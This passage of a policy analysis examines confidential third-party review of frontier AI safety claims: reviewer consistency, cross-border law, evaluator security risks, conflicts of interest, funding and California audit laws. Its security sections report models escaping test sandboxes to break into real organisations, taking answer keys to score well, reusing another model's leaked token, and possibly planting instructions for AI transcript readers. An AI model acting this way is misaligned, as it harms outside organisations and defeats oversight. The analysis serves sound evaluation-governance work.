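The organisers choose the host to stop authors from shopping for a lenient one, but the right to petition against a host weakens this safeguard. If two hosts cover biology and an author gets one excluded, the author has in effect chosen the other. A previous adversarial dealing is a particularly loose ground for exclusion, since a company could cite any critical review that the host had published about it. The organisers could discourage this by publishing the number of petitions, their grounds and their outcomes. This would add little work, since hosts would already publish annual reports on their workload.

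The proposal relies on a review in the scheme's third year to guard against a loss of hosts. If the number of hosts falls below a "viability threshold", the organisers must recruit more or scale the scheme back. Vishwarupe and colleagues do not give the threshold. A simple count would also include hosts that stay on the register after their governments have moved them to other work. Counting the hosts willing to review each subject would be more useful.

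### Checking whether hosts apply the same standard

The remedy for inconsistent standards is the central panel's audit, and this is where the small size of the pilot causes the most trouble. Suppose one host approves 90% of the claims it reviews and another approves 70%. That is a large difference, and authors would care about it. To have an 80% chance of detecting it with the usual 5% significance test, the panel would need *n* reviews from each host:

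> n = ( 1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) )² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.9, p₂ is 0.7 and p̄ is their average, 0.8. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The formula gives 62 reviews from each host, or 124 in all. At five papers a cycle and one cycle a year, the panel would need about 25 years.

A single cycle could not settle whether the two hosts are equally strict, even if one approved all three of its papers and the other rejected both of its papers, the most lopsided result possible. If the hosts were equally strict and three of the five papers deserved approval, the chance that all three went to the first host would be one in ten, twice the usual 5% limit for a significant result.

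More papers would not solve the problem either, because the hosts would be reviewing claims on different subjects, and a gap in approval rates could come from the claims or from the reviewers. A host that handles cyber claims might approve more of them because cyber evidence is better. MedPerf avoids this difficulty by sending the same model and scoring code to every hospital, so a gap between 95% and 63% has to come from the data or the way a hospital prepared them.

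Having two hosts independently review the same claims would separate these explanations. It would also require fewer papers, though how many fewer depends on how the hosts disagree. In the best case, the stricter host approves only claims that the other also approves. They then disagree on 20% of claims, always in the same direction. With 40 claims, the panel would expect eight disagreements, and if the hosts were equally strict, the chance of all eight going the same way would be under 1%. If the hosts' verdicts were unrelated, many disagreements would cancel out, and the panel would need about 65 claims.

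| Design | Papers needed | Reviews needed | Years at five papers a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each host reviews different papers | 124 | 124 | 25 |
| Both review the same papers; the stricter host approves only what the other approves | about 40 | about 80 | 8 |
| Both review the same papers; their verdicts are unrelated | about 65 | about 130 | 13 |

Eight years is still too long to wait for statistical evidence, but double review is useful sooner because each disagreement comes with two sets of reasons. In the Frontier-7B example, the judge model disagreed with human graders 8% of the time. If one host approved the claim with a caveat and the other refused until someone had regraded the answers, the central panel could see the problem without a significance test. It could then write a rule about judge errors near a threshold, which every host could apply the next year.

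The proposed co-review would not produce this information. It happens only when no host clearly fits, and because one host leads, the two would presumably agree on a single statement. Calibration requires each host to write its verdict before seeing the other's. This would double the time needed for the pilot, from 200–300 hours to 400–600.

The central panel could also send every host the same invented evidence package with deliberate faults, such as a mislabelled model version or a scoring rule that misses partial answers. The panel would know the right answer, which it never will for a real claim, and the packages would not count towards the cap on papers. At the proposal's estimate of 40 to 60 hours a review, sending one package to four hosts would take 160 to 240 hours. Hosts might look harder at a package they suspected was a test, so the results might overstate how well they usually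 review.

Both approaches are better than the proposed audit of sampled adequacy statements, because a lenient host can write a statement that reads just as well as a strict host's.

### The network that already exists

Ten governments and regional bodies already cooperate on testing AI. They formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024 and have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The UK coordinates the network in 2026. India, which Vishwarupe and colleagues expect to supply a host, is not a member.

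The network now concentrates on the science of evaluation and is not a review body. At a meeting in San Diego in 2025, members agreed that evaluators should report their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work, and that tests should cover different languages and cultures. They did not agree on what information evaluators should share or withhold, or on how flexible a common report template should be, and hosts in a federated review would need answers to both.

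Members have also run joint tests, in which several institutes test the same model. These come closer to double review than anything in the Oxford proposal's pilot, because the institutes can compare their results. But the institutes are comparing their own measurements, and two of them could get the same results and still disagree on whether a developer's confidential evidence was good enough.

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice*, its guidance for outside evaluators. Some of its recommendations could serve as common rules for hosts, who can check them with little room for disagreement. Under the guidance, evaluators should keep the full record of a test, including the judge model's outputs, the model version, the code version and all settings. They should check a judge model against human graders on a representative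 sample. They should also avoid adjusting their prompts on the questions they use for the final score, and the guidance suggests reserving 20% to 30% of the questions for that score. If the developer of Frontier-7B had tuned its method on its own 2,400 prompts, this rule would have left 480 to 720 for the reported result.

The guidance covers only existing automated tests. It leaves out attacks on a model's safeguards, tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps people do harm. Most of the claims that would reach a confidential host fall into these categories. The guidance also leaves out the interpretation of results, where two careful hosts are most likely to differ. The network would have to extend the guidance a long way before using it as a common standard for review.

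### Moving secrets across borders

Because the proposal assigns claims by subject, not country, the best-qualified host will often be abroad. Several kinds of law can prevent a developer from sending its evidence there. Transcripts may contain personal data, and the EU's data-protection regulation limits transfers of such data outside the EU. Weapons-related prompts may fall under export controls, which in some countries treat showing controlled information to a foreigner as an export. A reviewer who logs in from abroad could therefore break the law without copying anything. A classified test, such as the US government's cyber benchmark, could go to a foreign host only if the two governments agreed. Contracts can also prevent sharing, as Epoch's agreement with OpenAI did for FrontierMath.

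The proposal's only remedy for this is to let authors petition for another host. Seven days is a short time for a company's lawyers to work out whether another country's institute may receive a set of biology prompts, and the answer may depend on who works there. The organisers could reduce the problem by asking about legal restrictions at submission, before they choose a host.

MedPerf's developers want to settle most of the legal terms in advance by having every participant accept a standard agreement that, for example, forbids reverse-engineering a model or extracting data from it. Because the software fixes most of the technical safeguards, the parties have less to negotiate each time. Karargyris and colleagues say that technology cannot replace the legal obligations. Review hosts could sign a similar standing agreement before the first claim arrives, so the conference would not have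 to negotiate a new one for each paper.

For evidence that cannot legally leave a country, a local host could do the review and share only its adequacy statement. Vishwarupe and colleagues point to a precedent in medicine, where national regulators recognise one another's findings on clinical trials under formal agreements. But each host would have to trust the others' standards, and the best way to test those standards is double review, which requires two hosts to see the same evidence. For this test, hosts in every country could review an invented package of harmless questions, which would contain nothing that the law restricts.

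## Reviewers as a security risk

Each person who can open a confidential package adds a way for its contents to leak. In May 2026 Hurel and colleagues mapped these risks for the Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce, which RUSI convened with Google's support. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, governments and civil society. Their map covers companies and independent researchers who test closed models, but not government testers.

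### Seven risks

The taskforce named seven kinds of risk:

- *Model theft*: someone gets a working copy, either by taking the weights or by distillation.
- *Capability reconstruction*: someone learns enough about the training methods to build a similar model.
- *Model manipulation*: someone alters the model itself, for example by planting a backdoor.
- *Jailbreak or safety bypass*: someone gets past the safeguards without changing the model.
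- *Accidental exposure*: sensitive material gets out through a mistake or weak protection.
- *Credential compromise*: an attacker obtains an evaluator's login.
- *Access persistence*: an evaluator's access stays open after the work ends, and someone uses it.

The taskforce then rated how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. The paper's summary counts six kinds of access, but the matrix has eight rows. "High" means that the access is a primary means of attack, and that the attack would be much harder without it. "Medium" means that the access helps, and "low" means that it contributes little. Four of the rows show how much the ratings vary:

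| Access | Model theft | Model manipulation | Jailbreak | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading outputs | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading weights and other internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing weights or safety controls | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Evaluation data and results | Not applicable | Low | Medium | High |

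An evaluator who can read a model's weights could steal them, whereas one who can only send prompts would need a great many to distil a copy. Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model the riskiest kind of access.

The last row matters most to a secure-review host, which would mainly hold prompts, scoring rules and results. Hurel and colleagues put this material among the least risky overall and rate its contribution to real-world harm as low. That rating looks too low for a package like Frontier-7B's, because the scoring rules for 2,400 weapons prompts would reveal many of the right answers. The ratings come from expert judgement and published incidents, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative.

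### Who bears the controls

For each risk, the taskforce proposed technical, procedural and contractual controls. These are some of them:

| Risk | Technical | Procedural | Contractual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Enclaves for access to weights; environments that allow no exports | Session logs; screening of staff | Duty to destroy data afterwards |
| Capability reconstruction | Interfaces limited to the agreed task | Need-to-know approval; review of query patterns | Ban on logging outputs in ways that would allow distillation |
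| Credential compromise | Hardware security keys; minimal privileges | Training; monitoring for unusual activity | Security assessment of the evaluator before access; notice of breaches |
| Access persistence | Logins that expire automatically | Checklists for ending access | Fixed end dates |

The developer is responsible for all the technical controls and for the procedural controls against capability reconstruction. The developer and evaluator share responsibility for the contractual controls and the remaining procedural ones. Making the evaluator solely responsible for none of the controls suits a test that runs on the developer's systems, but it leaves a gap when the evaluator builds the test environment.

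The list of controls also has no entry for model manipulation, the main danger of the riskiest kind of access. Sandboxed fine-tuning, which the taskforce lists under jailbreaks, would cover part of that danger.

### Leaks through people with permission

In February 2023 Meta gave LLaMA, a model still in development, to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, later appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues class this as accidental exposure, although someone must have uploaded the files. They also cite an Anthropic contractor that left a folder publicly accessible online. The folder contained guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models, and there was no evidence of misuse.

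A case in April 2026 more closely resembled a review. Anthropic had limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to selected organisations. A small group from a private online forum gained access to it on the day Anthropic announced the release, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report. The group reportedly used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and worked out the model's location with help from another company's data breach. Fortune (2026) reported that the group still had access when Bloomberg published its report.

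Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person, along with documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor or affected its own systems.

If that is what happened, a hardware key might not have helped, since a contractor who wants to share access can log in and let someone else use the session. Monitoring had a better chance of catching the misuse. The group reportedly avoided hacking tasks to escape detection, but an evaluator's account that never runs an evaluation should look odd.

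### One supplier, four developers

In the spring of 2026, a test environment at Irregular failed without any misconduct by the company's staff, and nobody noticed until July. Irregular, which Hurel and colleagues had listed among the specialist evaluators, tests models' hacking abilities in simulated networks. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but some of the machines did.

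On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incident was in April. Anthropic found all three incidents by searching 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed anything.

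Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular. It wrote that either company could have caught the problem by checking network connections beforehand or watching the logs, and that it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also attributes most of the trouble to internet access controls, and acknowledges that the company's staff had picked a fictional company name that matched a real web address. Irregular reported no evidence that any customer's own systems or data had leaked.

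The two accounts do not fully match. Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, while Anthropic wrote that its three incidents each involved a different scenario. Irregular may be referring only to the mistaken company name, which it discusses most. Anthropic said it was arranging for METR to review all the transcripts, which could settle the question.

Public disclosure took seven weeks. OpenAI (2026) reported its case on August 4, and Meta confirmed one the same week. On August 7 Irregular declined to tell a reporter whether other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Six weeks later Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems. Irregular then said that all four developers' cases were the same issue and that it had told the developers in late July (Constantin, 2026,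 *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*).

Irregular said it had timed its account to follow its customers' statements. That is normal for a supplier, but as a result the public first heard that several AI companies had each lost control of a model, when much of the problem was one supplier's set-up. The taskforce's controls require evaluators and developers to report incidents but set no deadline for telling the public. A contract could let an evaluator announce how many clients an incident had affected, without naming them, after a fixed number of days.

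UK AISI, a government tester, had trouble too. According to OpenAI, it deliberately gave models internet access during a hacking test that began on July 25, and later identified 19 events in which models from two developers went beyond the permitted scope. Its monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. UK AISI is among the intended hosts in the Oxford proposal, so the taskforce excluded some of the most likely hosts when it left out government testers.

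### What changed afterwards

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, then resumed them under new conditions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the following:

- Run tests in a hardened sandbox, with no internet access by default, and verify this before each evaluation.
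- Keep the keys to the developer's interface outside the sandbox.
- Before testing begins, have the model itself look for ways out, under close human supervision.
- State the limits as instructions ("you should not access the internet") and not as facts about the environment, which may turn out to be false.
- Monitor the model live and stop any run that leaves its scope.

These conditions cover much of what the taskforce's list leaves out, because they bind the evaluator who builds the environment. Irregular disabled the affected test, reviewed its logs and said it was expanding manual review. OpenAI said it would review its terms for outside testing, including when testers may enable internet access and how quickly they must report incidents.

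Anthropic also admitted that its security drive earlier in the year had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had generally checked only a sample of transcripts after the fact. The three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006. A random 1% sample would have had only a 6% chance of including any of the six, and even a 10% sample would have missed all of them more than half the time. A confidential panel that samples transcripts can likewise measure a common fault, such as a judge model that errs on 8% of answers, but it will usually miss a rare breach.

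### The tested model as an intruder

Hurel and colleagues distinguished between deliberate attacks by people, unintended failures and misbehaviour by the model, but their map mainly covers the first two. A host also has to plan for the third, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. OpenAI reported that its models had taken the test's solutions from Hugging Face's database.

A secure-review host would store similar material, including answer keys, scoring rules and perhaps other developers' transcripts. If the host reruns a test on an agent that can use software tools, and the agent's machine can reach this material, the agent could look up the answers to get a high score, even if it is not hostile to the host.

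Anthropic's August report describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could cheat. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems to succeed at its task. The model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. Another language model simulated the effects of every action, so the experiment shows that the trained model was willing to attack but gives little evidence about whether the attacks would have worked.

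Models from different developers can also affect one another at the same institution. In the UK AISI test, an OpenAI model reused an access token that another company's model had left publicly accessible.

A panel that only reads documents avoids all of this. A host that runs models should keep its archive on a separate network, test one developer's model at a time, and load the answer key only after the model has shut down. It should also confirm that every task is solvable, because agents facing an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it, according to Anthropic. If the host uses AI agents to read transcripts, it should remember that the tested model could have included instructions to the reader.

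### What stricter controls cost

Some protections, such as expiring logins and hardware keys, don't reduce what reviewers can see. Others limit what reviewers can find out, and Hurel and colleagues' first recommendation is not to let security concerns impede safety-critical evaluation.

Restricting reviewers to prompts and outputs is the clearest example. Tlaie and Farrell compare this to doing biology without a microscope. In 2025 they considered on-site review the best format but unfeasible. METR and Redwood's six days at OpenAI have since shown that it can work for a small team. On-site review keeps the secrets in one building, but the developer also controls who comes in and what they may look at.

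Containment can also make a test less realistic. Irregular argues that some hacking tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. Anthropic now allows exceptions if it can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its scope. These exceptions depend on monitoring, and Irregular warns that existing tools flag most of the legitimate attacks in a hacking test as suspicious.

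Two of the taskforce's controls could work against the review. A developer that reviews an evaluator's query patterns to spot distillation will also learn what the secret test contains. An automated check that reports only volume and repetition would reveal less. A duty to destroy data protects the developer from later leaks, but Anthropic found April's incident in July only because the transcripts still existed. Destroying a panel's files would also prevent anyone from re-examining a finding that is later disputed.

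### Many secrets in one place

Irregular's faulty set-up affected four developers because all four used it. A secure-review host would concentrate the risk further, since it would store their secrets as well as test their models.

Suppose ten developers each submit one package, and any institution that holds packages has a 2% chance of a serious breach in a year (an invented figure). If ten evaluators hold one package each, there is an 18% chance that at least one package leaks, but almost no chance that all ten do. If a single host holds all ten, it has a 2% chance of losing them all. The average loss is 0.2 packages a year either way. The host has a lower average loss only if its chance of a breach is below 2%.

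A single host could afford better security than ten small evaluators and would have fewer entry points to protect. But a thief would gain ten times as much from breaking in, and Hurel and colleagues list state-sponsored groups among the main threats for model theft. Nobody has run such a host for AI evaluations, so there is no track record to show which effect is larger. Dividing the work among several hosts limits how much one breach could expose. But the best way to compare the hosts' standards is to have two of them review the same claims, which puts each package in two places.

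A host can make itself a less attractive target by holding less. Weights can stay with the developer, and most reviews need only the prompts, scoring rules and transcripts. When a review ends, the host could encrypt the files under a key that it splits with the developer, so neither can open them alone. This would preserve the evidence for a later dispute, and a thief who broke into the host between reviews could not read the files.

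## Who chooses, pays and checks the reviewers

Readers of a confidential review see only a verdict and a few caveats, so they cannot judge the reviewer by checking the work, as they could if the evidence were public. A captured reviewer, meaning one who serves the interests of the company under review, can publish the same verdict and caveats as a careful one.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of the safety claims that go to review are sound. A careful reviewer approves 95% of the sound claims and 10% of the unsound ones, while a captured reviewer approves everything. An approved claim then has a 97% chance of being sound if the reviewer was careful, but only an 80% chance if the reviewer was captured, the same as with no review. A reader who thinks the two kinds of reviewer are equally likely can be only 88% confident that an approved claim is sound.

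A track record would eventually tell the reviewers apart, but slowly. The careful reviewer approves 78% of claims, and so has a 29% chance of approving all five papers in a pilot the size of the Oxford proposal's. Until there is a longer record, readers have to judge by who chooses, pays and checks the reviewer.

### Who picks the reviewer

Developers usually choose their own reviewers. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, says its member firms use third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves each firm to decide when an assessment is needed. Anthropic gave its risk reports to METR, and OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

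A reviewer can still criticize the company that chose it. METR, for example, published its finding that Anthropic's evidence on automated research was inadequate. But the investigators at OpenAI acknowledged that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders had influenced their drafting. They took no payment, so a ban on fees would not have removed this pressure.

A developer also limits what a reviewer can find by deciding what to show. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes that the access an evaluator gets can shape its entire method. A developer that wants to avoid questions about a model's internals can hire a firm that tests models only by prompting them.

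Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for favourable auditors. Standard terms would stop a company from negotiating a more lenient review, but not from hiring a more lenient auditor. The Oxford proposal would prevent this by having the conference's organisers assign each claim to a host. But its appendix on reviewers does not explain who appoints the panel's members or how anyone could remove one during a three-year term. It sets penalties for authors, up to rejection of the paper, but none for reviewers who break the rules.

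### The Oxford conflict rules

Vishwarupe and colleagues modelled their panel on a 2025 proposal by Homewood and colleagues for third-party compliance reviews, in which outsiders check whether a company follows its own safety framework. Their main text restricts the panel to unaffiliated academics and staff of national AI safety institutes, but their appendix also admits researchers from evaluation organisations such as METR. Under the main text's rule, METR could host a review of a cyber-attack claim, as the proposal suggests elsewhere, but its staff could not sit on the central panel that checks the result.

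The appendix sets these rules:

- Academics must hold a tenured or tenure-track post and have had no funding from a frontier AI developer in the past 24 months.
- An evaluation organisation may supply members only if no single frontier developer provides most of its funding.
- Members must step aside if they have written a paper with one of the authors in the past five years.
- They must also step aside if they have had a funding relationship with the submitting organisation in the past 24 months, if they own more of its shares than an ordinary index fund would give them, or if an immediate family member works there.
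- Members declare their conflicts in writing at the start of each cycle and confirm them when they receive a paper.
- Industry researchers may advise on a particular claim when no voting member has the expertise, but they cannot vote, and the adequacy statement must record their input.

These rules would catch most obvious conflicts, but the majority-funding test is the weakest. An organisation that gets 40% of its money from one developer and 30% from each of two others would pass, although it depends entirely on the industry it reviews. Its staff might have to step aside from claims by those three companies, depending on whether an employer's funding counts as a member's own, but they could still rule on claims by a rival.

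The five-year rule also differs between the main text, which refers to prior "collaboration", and the appendix, which refers to co-authorship. METR's staff have worked closely with Anthropic and OpenAI, so the main text's version might exclude them from reviewing either company's claims, while the appendix's version would exclude only those who had published with the authors.

The rules also do not cover a reviewer's next job. A panel member could approve a company's claim in December and join the company in January. Brundage and colleagues call for cooling-off periods before people move from a developer to an auditor or back. That would be a sensible addition, although it would discourage some good candidates, because AI companies are the main employers of people with these skills.

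Panel members in the Oxford scheme sign by role rather than by name, which protects them from retaliation by a company that may one day be their employer. Forum AI, by contrast, uses no anonymous raters. Its *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* argues that experts with public reputations to protect are harder to capture or pressure quietly. That argument is weaker when the evidence is secret, because outsiders rarely find out that a named expert got something wrong. But names do let outsiders look for conflicts of interest that a member failed to declare. A conference could publish the names of all its panel members without revealing how each one judged a particular claim.

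### How recusal shrinks a small pool

Strict conflict-of-interest rules can leave too few reviewers. Frontier AI papers often have many authors, and each one makes it more likely that a panel member has to step aside.

Suppose a panel member has a 2% chance of having published with any particular author in the past five years. For a paper with *n* authors, the chance *c* that the member has a conflict is:

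> c = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

The table applies this to a panel of seven that needs at least five members to proceed. It treats the members' conflicts as independent.

| Authors on the paper | Chance that a given member must step aside | Chance that at least five of seven remain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 98% |
| 20 | 33% | 57% |
| 50 | 64% | 7% |

The 2% figure is hypothetical, but large papers on AI safety are common. Brundage and colleagues' paper on auditing has 48 authors, including researchers from METR, Apollo Research, GovAI, Stanford, MIT and Epoch AI. Many of the people best qualified to sit on a review panel are among them. Under a five-year co-authorship rule, if any one of them submitted a safety claim before 2031, the other 47 could not review it.

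The organisers could exclude only the co-authors of a paper's main contributors, or disregard papers with more than, say, 20 authors. They could also recruit a larger pool and draw a panel from it for each claim. If the pool had 30 members, each with a 64% chance of conflict, about 11 would remain on average, enough for a full panel. But Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that qualified reviewers are scarce.

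A stricter conflict-of-interest rule can therefore produce a worse panel if it removes everyone who understands the evidence. For a claim about weapons biology, a reviewer who once co-wrote a survey with one of fifty authors is probably a smaller risk than a reviewer who cannot tell whether the scoring rules are right. The adequacy statement already has to list members who stepped aside, and it should also record any exceptions the organisers grant.

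### Who pays

A reviewer who depends on the company's fees has a reason to be lenient. For example, a firm that charges $500,000 a year and expects to keep a client for five years would give up $2 million in later fees if it lost the client over a harsh first report.

SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover the costs of an assessment and sometimes accepts nothing, and it discloses which in every public report. It never accepts funding that depends on the results, and it gives developers no organisational or financial control over its work. These commitments expand on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators to which SecureBio belongs. AEF-1 also covers access, analytic independence, methods and the protection of sensitive information, which makes it a useful checklist, but the evaluators wrote it themselves. A ban on contingent fees also leaves in place the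 main incentive to please the client, who can hire someone else next year.

Donations raise similar questions. AVERI, which tested Gemini in the 2026 enclave pilot, had raised $7.5 million by its launch, according to The Decoder. Its donors include the AI Underwriting Company and employees of leading AI companies. Brundage, who founded AVERI, said these employees want more accountability, which is plausible. The Oxford rules would not clearly cover the employees' gifts, because they come from individuals rather than their employers.

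Frontier AI companies could also pay evaluators through a common AI Assessment Fund, as Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the initial money. Evaluators would then not depend on a single client, but they would still depend on the industry if the same companies decided which evaluators to fund, so the fund would need outside trustees.

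In the Oxford pilot, developers would pay nothing. The hosts would provide the secure facilities and pay the reviewers. If no host could pay them, the conference's foundation would. If the host is a national institute, taxpayers would bear the cost.

### A test of independent auditing in Gujarat

The best evidence on these arrangements comes from industrial pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment with 473 plants that tested an alternative.

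They picked about half of the plants at random and changed four things:

1. A plant no longer chose its auditor. The researchers assigned one at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plant could not withhold payment.
3. Independent technicians revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements, a procedure known as back-checking.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

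Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, but independent measurements found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied.

Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings, compared with the others. More honest reports apparently made polluting riskier, because the regulator could impose heavy penalties on the worst offenders.

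### What carries over to AI

The experiment shows that an audit market can produce mostly false reports even when every auditor is nominally independent, and that changing how auditors are chosen and paid can largely fix this. AI reviews share the features that caused this problem. Developers usually choose the reviewer, some also pay for the review, and outsiders cannot repeat the measurement.

The comparison breaks down in several places:

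- *There is less to measure.* A technician can put a probe in the same chimney and get a number. Nobody can measure whether a safety claim is "adequately supported". Back-checkers could still regrade a sample of answers, count the runs in the server logs and confirm which version of the model the developer tested.
- *There are few reviewers.* Random assignment needs many interchangeable auditors. With only one or two hosts able to handle a biology claim, there is little to randomise.
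- *Plants had to accept audits.* Most AI developers can decline one. A company might refuse a randomly chosen reviewer on security grounds, and sometimes it would be right to.
- *The regulator could punish polluters.* If a negative review has no consequences, a more honest reviewer may not change what a developer does.

The researchers also introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. A pooled fund might achieve little if companies still chose the reviewer and nobody checked the results. There is no sign that reviewers of AI systems are as deferential to companies as the Gujarat auditors were. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic suggest they are less so, although a few careful reviews by a non-profit are weak evidence about a larger commercial market.

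Back-checking is probably the easiest change to copy. If a second team repeated one of the five reviews in each Oxford pilot cycle, the work would increase by a fifth, or 40 to 60 hours. The chance of catching any one bad approval would be only 20%, but if a reviewer approved one bad claim every year for three years, the chance of catching at least one would be 49%. That is enough to worry a reviewer who values their reputation, provided nobody knows in advance which review the second team will repeat. The host must also keep the files for back-checks to work.

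### Unfavourable findings that never appear

Companies and reviewers have mostly argued over redactions and vetoes, but the Oxford procedure creates another way for a bad result to stay hidden. The adequacy statement appears in the published paper, so if the conference rejects the paper or the authors withdraw it, the public never sees the statement.

Suppose panels review ten claims and find four inadequate, and their authors withdraw those four. Readers then see six approvals and no failures. The authors could submit the withdrawn claims elsewhere without mentioning the first review.

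A public register would stop companies from hiding rejected or abandoned reviews. Before each review, the host would list the claim in general terms, with the date and the type of evidence. It would later record whether the panel had approved the claim, rejected it or stopped because the authors withdrew. Medical researchers register clinical trials for the same reason. A listing would reveal that a company had made a safety claim, which could be commercially sensitive before a launch, so the host could publish each listing after a fixed delay.

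Companies should still be able to point out factual errors in an audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving them structured opportunities to do so, with limits to keep them from influencing the conclusions. One simple limit would be to keep a written record of the company's comments and the auditor's replies, so that whoever later checks the auditor can see what changed and why.

### Correcting a reviewer's mistakes

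Reviewers can make honest errors in both directions. Under the proposed Oxford procedure, authors could appeal a decision about the disclosure tier through the conference's existing process, which would allow one extra panel meeting for their rebuttal. The proposal adds no way to contest the panel's judgement of the evidence.

Readers cannot appeal a panel's decision. Authors have good reason to contest a wrongful rejection but none to contest a wrongful approval, so the errors that would most mislead the public are the least likely to be challenged. A host could let outside researchers submit specific doubts, such as evidence that a widely used judge model passes dangerous answers in a certain format. The panel would have to reply publicly that it had checked the point, or that the doubt was justified and the statement needed amending. It could do this without revealing the prompts.

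SecureBio partly follows this practice. It publishes errata when it finds mistakes or changes its mind, and it states in its reports when it lacked the access to assess something. METR likewise corrected its account of Anthropic's employee survey after seeing the underlying records.

Findings can also go out of date even if no one made a mistake. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors list the assumptions behind each conclusion, and that the conclusion lapse automatically when any of those assumptions no longer holds. An approval of Frontier-7B would lapse if its developer gave it web-browsing tools, because the panel had reviewed it without them.

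### Public, private or mixed reviewers

Government institutes have the strongest case for reviewing dangerous or secret evidence. They can give staff security clearances, they do not need fees from developers, and lawmakers can give them a legal right to see evidence. A private firm testing for weapons uplift would have to negotiate for each of these. But a government that wants its own AI industry to win, or buys the industry's products, has conflicts of interest that a ban on co-authorship will not address. Its priorities can also change after an election.

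The best argument for private reviewers is that several can work at once, specialise, and criticise governments as freely as companies. Brundage and colleagues want an ecosystem of for-profit and non-profit auditors, partly to avoid relying entirely on governments for technical expertise, capacity and speed. Governments accept part of this argument. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are public bodies, calls third-party evaluators "crucial" to trusted adoption of AI. The main weakness of private review, as Gujarat showed, is that reviewers may shade their findings to suit the companies that choose and pay them.

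In a mixed system, private firms do the reviews and a public body reviews the firms. Brundage and colleagues model theirs on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US created in 2002 after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron. The board inspects the firms that audit public companies and can bar them from the work. Their version would be a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. This keeps private expertise and adds the back-checks used in Gujarat. On its own, though, it would not change who picks and pays the auditor, just as US companies still pay their own financial auditors.

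For claims about weapons, a public institute should probably lead, with outside specialists on its panel. For routine claims, the mixed system looks best if the overseer also assigns reviewers or controls a common fund. The overseer would need access to confidential packages to check anyone's work, so it would have to meet the same security standards as the hosts.

### What current rules require

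California has moved furthest towards a mixed system. The California Legislature's *SB 813* (2026), one of two laws that became official on September 9, 2026, creates *independent verification organisations*, which the state's Government Operations Agency designates as expert in assessing AI risks. The agency has until January 1, 2028 to act on their selection and regulation. It must also convene working groups on standards, and each designated organisation must submit an annual report. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary, so a developer need not hire such an organisation. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), the source of the bill was Fathom, which also writes about how to evaluate evaluators.

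An early version of the bill would have given developers a stronger reason to seek certification. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. This protection would also have given developers a reason to choose lenient certifiers. Legislators removed the provision, which reduces both incentives.

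The second law, the California Legislature's *AB 1405* (2026), regulates the auditors. The same agency must set up a public registry by January 1, 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", as the law defines it, without registering. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. Auditors may not seek or accept a job with a client during an audit, and may not take on an audit if a financial or other tie would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. State-licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of these duties, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

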